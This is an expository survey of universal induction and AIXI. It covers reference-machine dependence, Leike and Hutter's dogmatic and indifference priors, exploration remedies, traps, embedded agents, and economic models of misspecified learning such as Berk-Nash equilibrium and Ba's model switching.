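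Averaging over machines gives some protection against a bad reference machine. If the hyperprior gives the ordinary machine a weight of one in a thousand, the average's total log loss exceeds the ordinary machine's by at most 10 bits. Young wanted to model learning from many separate sequences, such as the documents used to train a language model. In that setting, the weights on the machines shift from one document to the next, and the total excess loss stays below a fixed limit, so the average excess per document goes to zero. A predictor can therefore learn which machine suits its data, as long as it didn't start with too little weight on that machine.

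### Simplicity from where one stands

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (September 2026) proposed giving up the search for an absolute measure of simplicity in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They argue that experience can't justify a starting bias either. Suppose a function on the numbers 0 to 18, with values in the same range, maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Of the 19^16 functions that fit, equally many give each possible value at 0. Learning from earlier problems which functions to expect doesn't help, because predicting the next problem from earlier ones is a learning problem of the same kind.

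Their alternative is to measure program length from an "information vantage point", which is all the information the learner already has. The reference machine can read this information while it runs a program. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a machine with internet access can download it with a short command, whereas no short command can retrieve next year's stock prices. A hypothesis gets a high weight if a short program can produce it from the information the learner already has. Anyone who prefers another programming language can store its interpreter with the rest of the information.

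The main theorem compares this predictor with any rival:

predictor's log loss − rival's log loss ≤ information in the rival's code about the data + a constant

The information term is the number of bits by which the rival's code would shorten a description of the data for someone who already has everything at the vantage point. The constant depends only on the reference machine. The older bound included the whole length of the rival's code. If that code contains a million random bits unrelated to the data, they add about a million bits to the older bound but almost nothing to the new one.

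A second theorem limits how much of this information anybody can create. If a program of 100 bits uses the vantage point and random numbers to generate rivals, the rivals contain on average at most about 100 bits of extra information about any given data. Ebtekar and colleagues also assume that all physical processes are computable, so the same limit applies to engineers and their brains. They conclude that no method a learner could realistically find would predict much better.

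The theorem guarantees only how well a learner predicts compared with other learners, so the learner can still be wrong about the world. Suppose a learner's background information makes "ten zeros, then ones" a shorter program than "all zeros", and the zeros continue. A learner with ordinary background information will predict better. This is consistent with the theorem, because the ordinary learner's advantage counts as information about the data that the other learner lacked.

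Predictions also depend on whether past data belong to the sequence or to the background. If a long run of zeros belongs to the sequence, the probability of a one falls towards zero as the run grows. If the zeros are only background for a new sequence, the probability that it starts with a one never falls below some fixed positive number. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that in the second case the predictor has to compete with predictors that face only the new sequence. So a large shared record doesn't by itself make forecasts on a new problem agree.

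Ebtekar and colleagues' method still needs a reference machine. They point out that one can build any finite stock of information into a new universal machine, and that their method is ordinary Solomonoff induction on that machine. They suggest that people should agree on one simple machine as a standard and keep their differences in the stored information. In their view, the exact choice of machine matters little if it has short interpreters for the languages people use.

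Several arguments in Sterkenburg's chapter apply to the proposal, although the chapter appeared six months earlier. Sterkenburg holds that the theory justifies all universal machines equally, because its guarantee comes from giving every computable hypothesis some weight and not from favouring simple ones. Any argument for a particular machine is then an argument for a particular bias, and has to be justified without relying on that guarantee. Ebtekar and colleagues offer such an argument, which is that learners can only use methods within their reach.

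Sterkenburg's other criticism is harder to answer. For any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine and a time limit that make the predictor an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Advice to approximate Solomonoff induction therefore rules out no computable predictor, and every approximation loses the guarantee that made Solomonoff induction attractive. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that their predictor is uncomputable and offer it as a limit for unbounded computing power. They leave the trade-off between computing time and data to other work.

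### Worlds that no reference machine includes

All universal machines can run the same programs, so changing the machine changes the weights on the hypotheses but not the hypothesis class. The class includes only worlds that some program can compute or approximate from below. Sterkenburg calls the restriction to computable worlds an inductive assumption like any other, and says it is hard to evaluate.

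Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on decision theory, gave an example of what this excludes. Suppose somebody hands the agent a box that is said to solve the halting problem. Given any program, the box reports whether the program will ever stop, and every answer that anyone manages to check is correct. A person might eventually believe that the box works. An agent using Solomonoff induction gives that hypothesis a probability of zero and can never raise it.

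The agent can still predict the box's answers well. Suppose it asks about the first million programs in order. A short routine could reproduce all the answers if it were given the number of those programs that stop. It would run them all side by side until that many had stopped, and the remaining programs would be the ones that never stop. The number fits in 20 bits, so the agent makes at most about 20 wrong guesses, plus one for each bit of the routine. Asking ten times as many questions adds only three or four bits to the number. The errors never end, because no program gives all the answers, but they become very rare.

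The predictor can do worse in other uncomputable worlds. Putnam's construction also works against the exact Solomonoff predictor, although no computer can then carry it out. If the world always produces the bit the predictor considers less likely, the predictor guesses wrong every time, while one of the two rules "always guess 0" and "always guess 1" is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't cover the number of wrong guesses. It does cover log loss, and by that measure the damage is small, because the predictor can keep its forecasts close to 50%.

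Defenders can still claim that no computable method would do much better in such worlds, at least in log loss. Sterkenburg objects that if only computable methods count, the universal predictor doesn't count either, because it isn't computable. Giving the reference machine its own halting box would widen the mixture to include Dai's box, but programs that use such a box have their own halting problem, which the new machine can't solve. Sterkenburg notes that the impossibility proofs apply again at each further level.

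## An AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior

Changing the reference machine adds only limited error to Solomonoff's predictor, because the invariance theorem limits how much weight any hypothesis can lose. This limit on error does not hold for an agent that chooses its own actions. Leike and Hutter showed that with a slightly altered reference machine, AIXI can follow a poor policy forever, even though its prior includes every computable world and its predictions keep coming true.

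### How AIXI chooses its actions

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, combines Solomonoff's prior with planning. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are environments, each of which gives the probability of every observation and reward after any history. The agent weights them with a universal prior and updates the weights with Bayes' rule.

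Early rewards count for more than later ones. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the next 460 steps carry 99% of the weight. Theorists call this span the effective horizon. The value of a policy is the weighted average of its expected rewards, so a policy that earns 0.4 at every step has a value of 0.4.

To choose an action, AIXI goes through three steps:

1. Calculate the value of every possible policy in every environment, given the history so far.
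2. Average each policy's values across the environments, using the posterior weights.
3. Take the next action of the policy with the highest average.

The agent repeats the calculation after each new observation. Since a policy can react to what the agent discovers, the averages already include the benefits of exploring.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, although another agent may do better in a particular environment. By the merging theorem, AIXI also learns the value of the policy it follows, but it may not learn the values of other policies.

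### A world that punishes any deviation

Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, however poor, and an ordinary universal mixture. They add a punishing world, which makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture for as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, it pays zero forever. The new mixture is

½ × punishing world + ε/2 × ordinary mixture

where ε is a small positive number. The weights add up to less than one, which the definition of a universal prior allows. By the mixing lemma the new prior is still universal, so the agent rules out nothing that it would ordinarily consider.

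Suppose the agent has followed the policy so far. The punishing world and the ordinary mixture then give the data the same probability, p, and the posterior weight of the punishing world is

½p / (½p + (ε/2)p) = 1/(1 + ε)

Since p cancels, no amount of data from following the policy can change this weight.

If the agent keeps following the policy, both parts of the mixture predict the same rewards, so the value is the same as under the ordinary mixture. If it deviates, it gets no reward in the punishing world and its value under the ordinary mixture is at most 1, so the overall value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. So whenever the policy's value under the ordinary mixture is above ε, the policy's next action is the only optimal one.

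Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, extends the proof to classes of environments that don't contain their own mixture. The extended proof pairs each environment with a copy that punishes the agent, and moves most of the environment's prior weight to that copy. Any Bayesian agent is vulnerable in this way if its hypotheses can include such copies and someone can choose the prior weights freely.

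### Two arms and four bits

For example, a slot machine might have two arms. Arm A always pays 0.4 and arm B always pays 0.9. The fixed policy is to pull arm A every time, and ε is 0.1.

The posterior weight of the punishing world stays at 1/1.1, or 0.909. Even if arm B were certain to give a reward of 1 forever under the ordinary mixture, the agent would value it at only 0.091. The agent values arm A at about 0.4, so it never tries arm B and loses 0.5 on every pull. This holds if arm A's value under the ordinary mixture is above 0.1 from the first pull. If it isn't, a smaller ε gives the same result.

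One pull of arm B would rule out the punishing world, because it would give a reward of 0.9, which is impossible in that world. The agent in the first section that turned down every coin flip considered only the next bet. AIXI considers its whole future and still refuses to pull arm B, because it believes that a single deviation would probably end all its future rewards.

The agent would risk trying arm B if it had little to lose. If arm A gave a reward of only 0.05, the agent would try arm B once its value under the ordinary mixture exceeded 0.55, since 0.55 × 0.091 is 0.05.

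The table shows how little the reference machine has to change. The last column gives how much longer ordinary programs are on the bad machine.

| ε | Weight of the punishing world | Most that arm B can seem worth | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.769 | 0.231 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 10 |

Four extra bits raise the upper bound on a predictor's total squared error by 2.8. In the bandit, they make the agent lose 5,000 units of reward over 10,000 pulls, and the loss keeps growing. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

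A rule that accepted only machines with short compilers would not exclude this one. An ordinary machine can imitate it using a program that contains the policy and the value of ε, and the policy "always pull arm A" is very short.

### Priors that make an agent indifferent or idle

Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior, for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose each action is a single bit. The altered machine reads m random bits at the start of its program and uses one per step to decide whether to flip the agent's action before passing it to the ordinary machine. The agent doesn't know the random bits, so whatever it does, the ordinary machine is equally likely to receive a 0 or a 1. Experience doesn't help, because each step uses a new bit. All policies therefore have the same value, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

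This prior is easier to dismiss as unnatural than the dogmatic prior. For an agent that lives for 1,000 steps, it requires a machine on which ordinary programs are 1,000 bits longer, and extending the agent's life without changing the machine removes the effect.

The thesis adds a prior aimed at AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl runs only programs that it can prove never overstate their own value. The prior uses an altered machine that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and would overstate values if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine behaves normally. But by Gödel's theorem, arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't approve any program to run.

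### Measuring intelligence with a universal prior

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same prior as the agent.

With a different prior, AIXI can get almost any score. Suppose the fixed policy collects close to the least possible reward on an ordinary machine. If ε is small enough, a dogmatic AIXI follows this policy until the remaining steps barely affect its score, so it scores close to the minimum on that machine.

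An unchanged AIXI can also score badly if the intelligence test uses a different prior. Consider a world that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and 1 forever otherwise. A prior with 99.9% of its weight on this world is still universal. When intelligence is measured with this prior, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. For some universal Turing machines, an agent that does nothing has nearly the highest possible intelligence.

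Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property. If two policies differ, some history leads them to choose different actions. One computable world reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the first policy's choice and 0 forever after the second's. Another world swaps these rewards, so each policy does better than the other in one of the two worlds.

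These results mean that AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior, which is how *From AGI to ASI* describes its optimality. They don't show that AIXI would behave badly if its prior were based on a universal Turing machine that people consider natural.

### Ordinary priors also stop exploring

A better prior would keep the agent from getting stuck in the bandit. But according to a theorem by Laurent Orseau, which Leike's thesis restates, every Bayes-optimal agent of this kind fails in some computable environment, whatever its prior.

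Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of ½, while a risky one leads to zero reward for the length of the effective horizon. If the agent kept trying the risky action forever, it would learn to expect almost no reward from it. But the true world keeps at least its prior weight, and the safe action gives ½ there, so the agent must eventually settle on the safe action for good. Another computable world is identical up to that point, but afterwards the risky action leads to rewards of 1. In that world the agent never discovers the change and gets ½ less per step than it could. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

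With the dogmatic prior, the same weakness appears immediately and in a very simple environment. In both cases the agent acts correctly according to its own prior, and it stops exploring because it expects to lose more reward by exploring than it would gain.

### Where the threat fails

The punishing world no longer keeps the agent on the fixed policy if the agent looks only one step ahead and has to predict a sequence, earning 1 for each correct bit and 0 for each wrong one. Suppose the fixed policy gets only every third bit right. With a long horizon, the policy is worth about 1/3, so a dogmatic AIXI follows it and does worse than random guessing. With a one-step horizon, the policy is worth almost nothing whenever the ordinary mixture assigns a high probability to its next guess being wrong. The agent then has almost nothing to lose by guessing the other bit, and the first reward it earns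 this way rules out the punishing world. A short horizon wouldn't help in the bandit, because the punishing world gives no reward on the first pull of arm B.

The other exception is a class of environments without permanent punishments. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Such a process is ergodic, roughly speaking, if the agent can always get back to where it was. A Bayesian agent's value converges to the best possible if all its hypotheses are ergodic processes with finitely many states and its effective horizon grows without limit. Exploring the whole environment to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps, which becomes a negligible part of the growing horizon. The guarantee fails with a fixed horizon, because a punishment that outlasts the horizon works like a permanent one.

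AIXI's mixture already covers every computable world, including the punishing one, so adding hypotheses can't help the agent recover. Someone has to change the prior weights, narrow the class to exclude worlds with permanent punishments, or make the agent explore.

### Making the agent explore

The usual remedies add exploration that the agent's prior wouldn't recommend:

- **BayesExp**, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, normally acts like AIXI but has phases in which it maximises the information it expects to gain. One pull of arm B would settle whether the punishing world is real, so it would try that arm.
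- **Thompson sampling** draws one environment at random from the posterior, follows the best policy for it over one effective horizon, and then draws again. In the bandit, it draws something other than the punishing world once in 11 attempts on average. If that environment favours arm B, the agent pulls it.
- **Optimism** means planning for the most favourable hypothesis still in play. An optimistic agent tries arm B as long as one such hypothesis promises more from it than from arm A. Peter Sunehag and Hutter proved that agents of this kind can also be asymptotically optimal.
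- **Knowledge-seeking** agents value information instead of reward. They learn to predict the results of every policy, including those they don't follow, but have no reason to use this knowledge to earn rewards.

According to the thesis, an agent can't just seek knowledge first and rewards later, because it would have to know when it had learned enough, and it can't check that without knowing the true environment. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) instead describes Inq, an agent that keeps switching between seeking knowledge and seeking rewards. The more Inq expects to learn from an exploratory expedition, the more likely it is to go on it.

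Kim and Lee (2026) use a simpler method in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. Their agent, AIQI, predicts its own future rewards for each action without modelling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small fixed probability it picks one at random. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount of 1% per step, their proof allows a random pick at most once in 10,000 steps on average. At that rate, an agent with two arms would pull the one it predicts is worse about once in 20,000 steps.

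The table compares the guarantees. The shortfall is the value of the best policy minus the value of the agent's own policy, both measured from the current step onwards.

| Agent | Guarantee in the long run | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | The average shortfall over all steps goes to zero | The horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling | The expected shortfall goes to zero | None on the horizon |
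| Inq | The shortfall goes to zero with probability one | The horizon stays below a fixed limit |
| AIQI | The shortfall ends up within a chosen tolerance, with probability one | A grain of truth about its own future rewards |

The first three also require the true environment to be in the hypothesis class. The guarantees don't depend on the reference machine, but they also don't limit how long the agent takes to meet them.

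The stronger guarantees require randomness. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that, for any tolerance under ¼, no deterministic policy can keep its shortfall below that tolerance in every computable environment. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) left open whether a random policy could bring the shortfall to zero with probability one. An agent called Inq later achieved this. Thompson sampling can't, because it keeps making serious mistakes, although they become rarer.

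Exploration can also lose a lot of reward when nothing dangerous happens. Leike and colleagues give an example with a safe arm that yields slightly less than 1 and many other arms that all yield 0, except for one that yields 1. Suppose there are 1,000 of these other arms and the safe one yields 0.99. Over 1,000 pulls, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the safe arm and loses 10 units of reward. Thompson sampling tries about 500 of the other arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 500 units.

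### Traps

The problem could also include an arm C that really does end all future rewards. Before trying arms B and C, the agent would have no data that distinguishes them. An agent that keeps exploring until it is sure of finding the best arm would eventually pull arm C too.

An agent in a trap where every action gives zero reward satisfies asymptotic optimality, because the best policy from then on is also worth zero. An agent that keeps getting 0.4 from arm A does not, because arm B would have given 0.9. Leike and colleagues say that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps and even requires it to explore them all, since any of them might hide something valuable. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

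*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves this formally. An agent whose shortfall goes to zero must try everything infinitely often, so it eventually causes every conceivable event either to happen or to become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which the paper calls being incapacitated. The theorem assumes that the agent can't keep getting near-maximal rewards forever, but the conclusion holds without that assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

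Leike and colleagues get a more useful guarantee by assuming that the environment is recoverable, which roughly means that an agent that has acted badly for a long time can regain nearly all the value by switching to the best policy. Under this assumption and with suitable discounting, Thompson sampling's average loss per step compared with the best policy goes to zero. The assumption excludes arm C. It is also very strong if the discount stays at 1% per step, because recovery must then get faster over time.

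A supervisor could also choose the agent's actions for a while. If the supervisor forced a dogmatic AIXI to pull arm B once, the payment would rule out the punishing world, and AIXI could use that knowledge. Hutter proved that if any agent can learn to act optimally in every environment in the class from data that another policy generated, AIXI does too. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI lacks this property, because it learns the value of its actions under the other policy. But the danger of traps remains unless the supervisor already knows which arms are safe.

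### Agents outside their own hypothesis class

AIXI's hypotheses describe a world that is separate from the agent. Because AIXI is uncomputable, no program in its class reproduces its behaviour, so in a world that contains a second AIXI its prior is misspecified, meaning that it gives the true world no weight. The dogmatic prior is a different problem because it does give the true world some weight. Work on "embedded" agents, which treat themselves as part of the world, has mostly dealt with misspecification.

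In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study an agent called joint AIXI, which uses one universal prior to predict both its actions and its observations. Because the actions come from outside the hypothesis class, they consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. In their test world, each reward is a copy of the agent's action bit. For some uncomputable sequence of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably sure of the next copied bit, although a person would see the rule immediately.

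The failure involves the fact that a universal prior's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than one, because some programs stop printing. If the agent rescales these probabilities to add up to one, it learns any deterministic environment, even when an adversary chooses its actions. No one knows whether this extends to random environments, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful actions by itself.

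*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) considers two interpretations of the missing probability. It could be the chance that the agent dies, or it could represent ignorance about what comes next. If it represents ignorance, the agent has a set of possible distributions, as in infra-Bayesianism, and can plan for the worst one. When the lowest possible reward is zero, this gives exactly the values that AIXI already uses, so a dogmatic AIXI gets no new reason to try arm B.

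Another approach widens the hypothesis class until it includes the agent, using a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Where a definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. Agents that share an oracle can have a grain of truth about one another. In that case, according to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), they eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. The paper also notes that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify.

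In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to build agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. A grain of truth makes these predictions converge on the history that actually occurs. The agents come to choose the best response to their own beliefs, but those beliefs can still be wrong about actions they never take, as in the economic models of the next section. A grain of truth therefore doesn't replace the extra exploration that Leike and Hutter suggest as a remedy for dogmatic priors.

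Self-AIXI, a 2023 agent that learns a model of itself as well as its environment, also needs random exploration. Kim and Lee report that the original proof of its asymptotic optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. They make the agent act at random at a small fixed rate, as AIQI does, and prove that its shortfall from optimal performance eventually falls within a tolerance that depends on the rate. Their proof still requires the agent's hypothesis classes to include both the true environment and the agent's own policy.

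## A monopolist and an investor whose choices hide their errors

The dogmatic AIXI agent never tried the better arm because someone had designed its prior to make it expect a penalty for trying. Economists have found that ordinary decision makers can get stuck even when no one has designed their beliefs that way, because their choices determine what they observe. A shop that charges a high price learns how many people buy at that price. Its beliefs about lower prices depend on its assumptions about demand. If those assumptions are wrong, the shop may never discover the mistake from its sales, or its beliefs may keep changing.

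### Two prices and two wrong demand curves

*Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) studies a monopolist who learns about demand from sales but whose prior excludes the true demand curve. The monopolist can switch back and forth between prices forever. The example below takes its numbers from *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) but has only two candidate demand curves.

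A firm with no costs can charge 2 or 10. At price p it sells 42 − 4p units on average, with normally distributed noise of variance 1. The firm considers only the two wrong demand curves in the table.

| Demand curve | Sales at price 2 | Sales at price 10 | Revenue at price 2 | Revenue at price 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter curve, 40 − 3p | 34 | 10 | 68 | 100 |
| Steeper curve, 40 − 3.5p | 33 | 5 | 66 | 50 |
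| Truth, 42 − 4p | 34 | 2 | 68 | 20 |

A firm that trusts the flatter curve charges 10, and one that trusts the steeper curve charges 2. If the firm averages the two curves and looks only at the next period, it charges 10 whenever its weight on the flatter curve is above one third.

At a price of 10, the firm sells about 2 units. The steeper curve's prediction is off by 3 and the flatter one's by 8. With this kind of noise, the KL divergence is half the squared error, which gives 4.5 nats for the steeper curve and 32 for the flatter one. A single period at 10 therefore moves the log-odds by an average of 27.5 nats towards the steeper curve, and the firm cuts its price to 2. There it sells about 34 units, which matches the flatter curve's prediction and is one more than the steeper curve predicts. That moves the log-odds back by only 0.5 nats per period, so they take about 55 periods at the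 low price to return to their earlier level, after which the firm tries 10 again.

In the long run, the firm charges 10 in one period out of 56, and each time it earns about 20 instead of 68. The agent with the 40% and 60% coins also never stopped changing its mind, but it did so by chance. The firm does so because each curve leads it to charge the price at which the other curve fits better.

### When a belief and a choice support each other

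Berk's theorem describes where beliefs end up when the data come from a fixed source. To cover agents whose choices affect the data, Esponda and Pouzo defined a Berk-Nash equilibrium. This is a choice, or a random mix of choices, that meets two conditions:

- The choice is optimal given the agent's belief.
- The belief puts all its weight on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, measured on the data that this choice produces.

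They prove that at least one such equilibrium exists under their assumptions, and that if an agent's behaviour settles, it settles on one of them. In the example, neither price is an equilibrium by itself. The only equilibrium is to charge 10 with probability 1/56 and give the flatter curve a weight of one third. The two curves then fit equally well, and the two prices look equally profitable. The cycling firm charges the two prices in these proportions, although its beliefs never settle.

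Letting the firm consider more demand curves doesn't remove the error if the true one is still not among them. In Esponda and Pouzo's own version, the firm considers every intercept from 33 to 40 and every slope from 3 to 3.5. In the only equilibrium, it charges 10 with probability 1/36 and believes that demand is 40 − 3.33p, which is wrong at both prices.

A self-confirming equilibrium is the special case in which the agent's belief gives exactly the right probabilities for the outcomes of every action it takes, but may be wrong about the actions it doesn't take. Suppose the firm can now charge any price and learn the intercept, but is sure that the slope is 3 when it is really 4. It ends up believing that demand is 36 − 3p and charging 6, the best price on that curve. It expects to sell 18 units, and on average it does. A price of 5.25 would bring in 110.25 per period instead of 108, but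 sales at a price of 6 don't reveal this to the firm.

A single number, the estimated intercept, summarises what this firm has learned. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove that beliefs and actions converge in models with such a summary if the actions and the possible states of the world are continuous. With gaps between the hypotheses, the firm may cycle again. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study a firm that considers two intercepts and sets its price by Thompson sampling, drawing a curve from its posterior each period. If the intercepts are 33 and 39, the prices are 5.50 and 6.50:

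| Price | Actual sales | Sales if the intercept is 33 | Sales if the intercept is 39 | Favoured intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.50 | 20 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 39, by 3 nats |
| 6.50 | 16 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 33, by 3 nats |

Sales at the low price favour the demand curve that recommends the high price, and vice versa, so the firm never settles on a price. The cycle would stop if the firm also considered every intercept between those of the two curves, just as adding every bias stopped it in the coin example. But the firm would then settle at a price of 6 while believing the wrong slope, and its sales would not reveal the error.

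Dai and colleagues show that this kind of cycle happens only if the firm underestimates how strongly buyers react to price. A firm that overestimates the reaction eventually sticks to one of its two prices, possibly the worse one.

An agent can fail to learn the truth even when its hypothesis class contains it. Once a firm settles on one price, every demand curve that predicts the sales it sees at that price fits its data equally well. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with a correctly specified model learns the wrong values with probability one under its own prior.

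### Patience and caution

In the first section, a more patient agent might have accepted a few bad bets to find out how the coin behaved. Patience is less clearly an advantage when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. According to Dai and colleagues, *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Drew Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Philipp Strack, 2017) showed that a myopic agent's beliefs converge while a patient agent's may not. A likely reason is that a patient agent keeps giving up immediate reward to get information, and when every hypothesis is wrong, new information can keep changing its beliefs. The result is specific to the paper's setting, since the firm that switches between 2 and 10 is myopic and still cycles.

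Caution doesn't guarantee stability either. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) considers an agent who fears that none of her models is true and hedges against that possibility. Her concern fades when a model explains past observations well and grows when none does, which leads to cycles in her behaviour.

### An agent that can replace its model

The firms above keep the same hypotheses forever. People do sometimes give up a theory that keeps failing, and Ba's "switcher" is meant to capture this. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), a revised version of the paper that introduced the switcher, explains how it works. A model in this sense is a set of hypotheses, called parameter values, with a prior over them. The agent uses one model at a time to update its beliefs and choose its actions. After each observation, it also calculates the Bayes factor:

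Bayes factor = probability of all the data under the rival model / probability of all the data under the current model

Each probability is an average over the model's parameter values, weighted by the prior. The agent switches to the rival if the Bayes factor rises above a threshold α > 1, and switches back if it later falls below 1/α.

A Bayesian would instead put a prior on both models and average their predictions. Ba argues that people can't reasonably assign probabilities to world views that contradict each other, such as Earth-centred and Sun-centred astronomy.

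A model persists against a rival if, with positive probability, the agent eventually stops switching and keeps the model. According to Ba's main theorem, a model can persist against every possible rival, including the true model, exactly when it has a self-confirming equilibrium that play can settle into. Play can settle into an equilibrium if an agent who used only this model would, with positive probability, eventually take only the equilibrium's actions.

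If a model has no such equilibrium, the true model keeps fitting the data better. This advantage adds up until it passes the threshold, so a more stubborn agent only takes longer to switch. The firm that moves between 2 and 10 would therefore abandon its two curves if it also considered the true one. A copy of the current model with its predictions moved slightly towards the truth also eventually replaces the original, so surviving every small revision is as hard as surviving every rival.

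If the model does have such an equilibrium, the model gives the true probabilities of everything the agent sees there, so the chance that a rival ever assigns the data more than α times the probability the model does is at most 1/α. This limit, which made hypercompression a warning sign in the regression experiment, here protects a wrong model from rivals because the agent never collects the data on which the model fails.

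Some self-confirming equilibria don't last. Ba's *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”* (2025, for the 2026 *American Economic Review* version) gives an example with two actions and three parameter values. In the equilibrium, the agent takes the first action and believes the middle value, which fits perfectly but makes both actions look equally good. The other two values fit equally badly, so the odds between them follow a random walk. However small their weights become, they break the tie, so the agent keeps leaving the equilibrium to take the second action whenever it gives the lower value more weight than the higher one.

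### Pessimists who stay out of the market

In a 2022 version of the paper, Ba applied the theorem to investors and found that those who are far too pessimistic about shares are more likely to stay wrong than those who are far too optimistic. To see why, suppose a savings account pays 0.3% a month, and shares return 0.7% on average with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Pessimists are sure that shares lose 1.3% a month on average, and optimists are sure that they gain 2.7%, so both are wrong by 2 points. Both know of a rival model with the correct average and will switch to it if the Bayes factor in its favor exceeds 20.

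The pessimists leave their money in savings. The two models make the same predictions about savings, so the Bayes factor stays at exactly one. The pessimists never switch, and they earn 0.4 points a month less than they could.

The optimists buy shares. Each month's return adds an average of 0.125 nats of evidence for the true model, and the threshold of 20 corresponds to 3.0 nats, so they switch after about two years. The pessimists would also switch after about two years if they had to hold shares.

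Pessimism prevents investors from discovering their error only if it is extreme enough to keep them out of shares. Investors who expect shares to return 0.4% a month are also too pessimistic, but they still prefer shares to savings, so they see the returns.

The example assumes that investors learn only from their own returns. But anyone can look up share prices without owning shares, and a pessimist who did so would get the same evidence as an optimist. The argument is more convincing where people have to take part to see the result, as when someone decides whether to start a business.

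Ba's later versions use an artist instead. The artist chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2, which costs effort × (effort + 0.5), and average sales are (effort + talent) × demand. The true talent is 1 and the true demand is 2, so the best effort is 1. The artist is sure of a wrong value for talent and estimates demand from sales.

An overconfident artist, who believes their talent is 2 when it is 1, blames disappointing sales on weak demand and works less. Eventually the artist makes no effort and estimates demand at 1. The artist expects sales of (0 + 2) × 1 = 2, and actual sales average (0 + 1) × 2 = 2, which matches that expectation exactly.

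An underconfident artist, who believes in a talent of 0, credits good sales to strong demand. At an effort of 1, average sales are 4, so the artist infers a demand of 4 and concludes that an effort of 2 would be best. At an effort of 2, average sales are 6, so the artist infers a demand of 3 and concludes that an effort of 1 would be best. The artist alternates between the two efforts, and since no single value of demand fits both results, a rival model with the right talent eventually replaces the artist's. Ba points out that this agrees with evidence that people are more often overconfident than underconfident. That evidence supports the theory only weakly, since people may also overrate themselves because it feels good.

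Echenique and Li (2025), in *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, find a similar asymmetry when people judge others. In one of their examples, a school is sure that a student is less able than she is. It attributes her good results to an unusually high return from studying, so it assesses her more closely to encourage effort. Closer assessment reduces the school's error about her studying, and there is only one equilibrium. If the school instead overestimates a student's ability, it concludes from her poor results that effort achieves little and assesses her less, which makes it even more pessimistic about effort. A small error about ability can then produce a large one about effort. The school never revises its belief about ability in this model, so the result doesn't show whether it would keep that belief if it also considered an alternative.

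### Why the prior has to be entrenched

Ba's main theorem is that a model with the right kind of equilibrium can persist for at least one prior over its parameter values. Ba also works out which priors are suitable. They must give a combined weight of at least 1/α to the parameter values that support the equilibrium.

Suppose a model has 50 equally weighted parameter values, only one of which supports a self-confirming equilibrium. As the agent plays the equilibrium, the data rule out the other 49. The model's average probability for the data is then 1/50 of the probability under the remaining value. The true model gives the data the same probability as that value does, so its Bayes factor approaches 50. An agent with a threshold of 20 switches to the true model, but one with a threshold of 100 may not.

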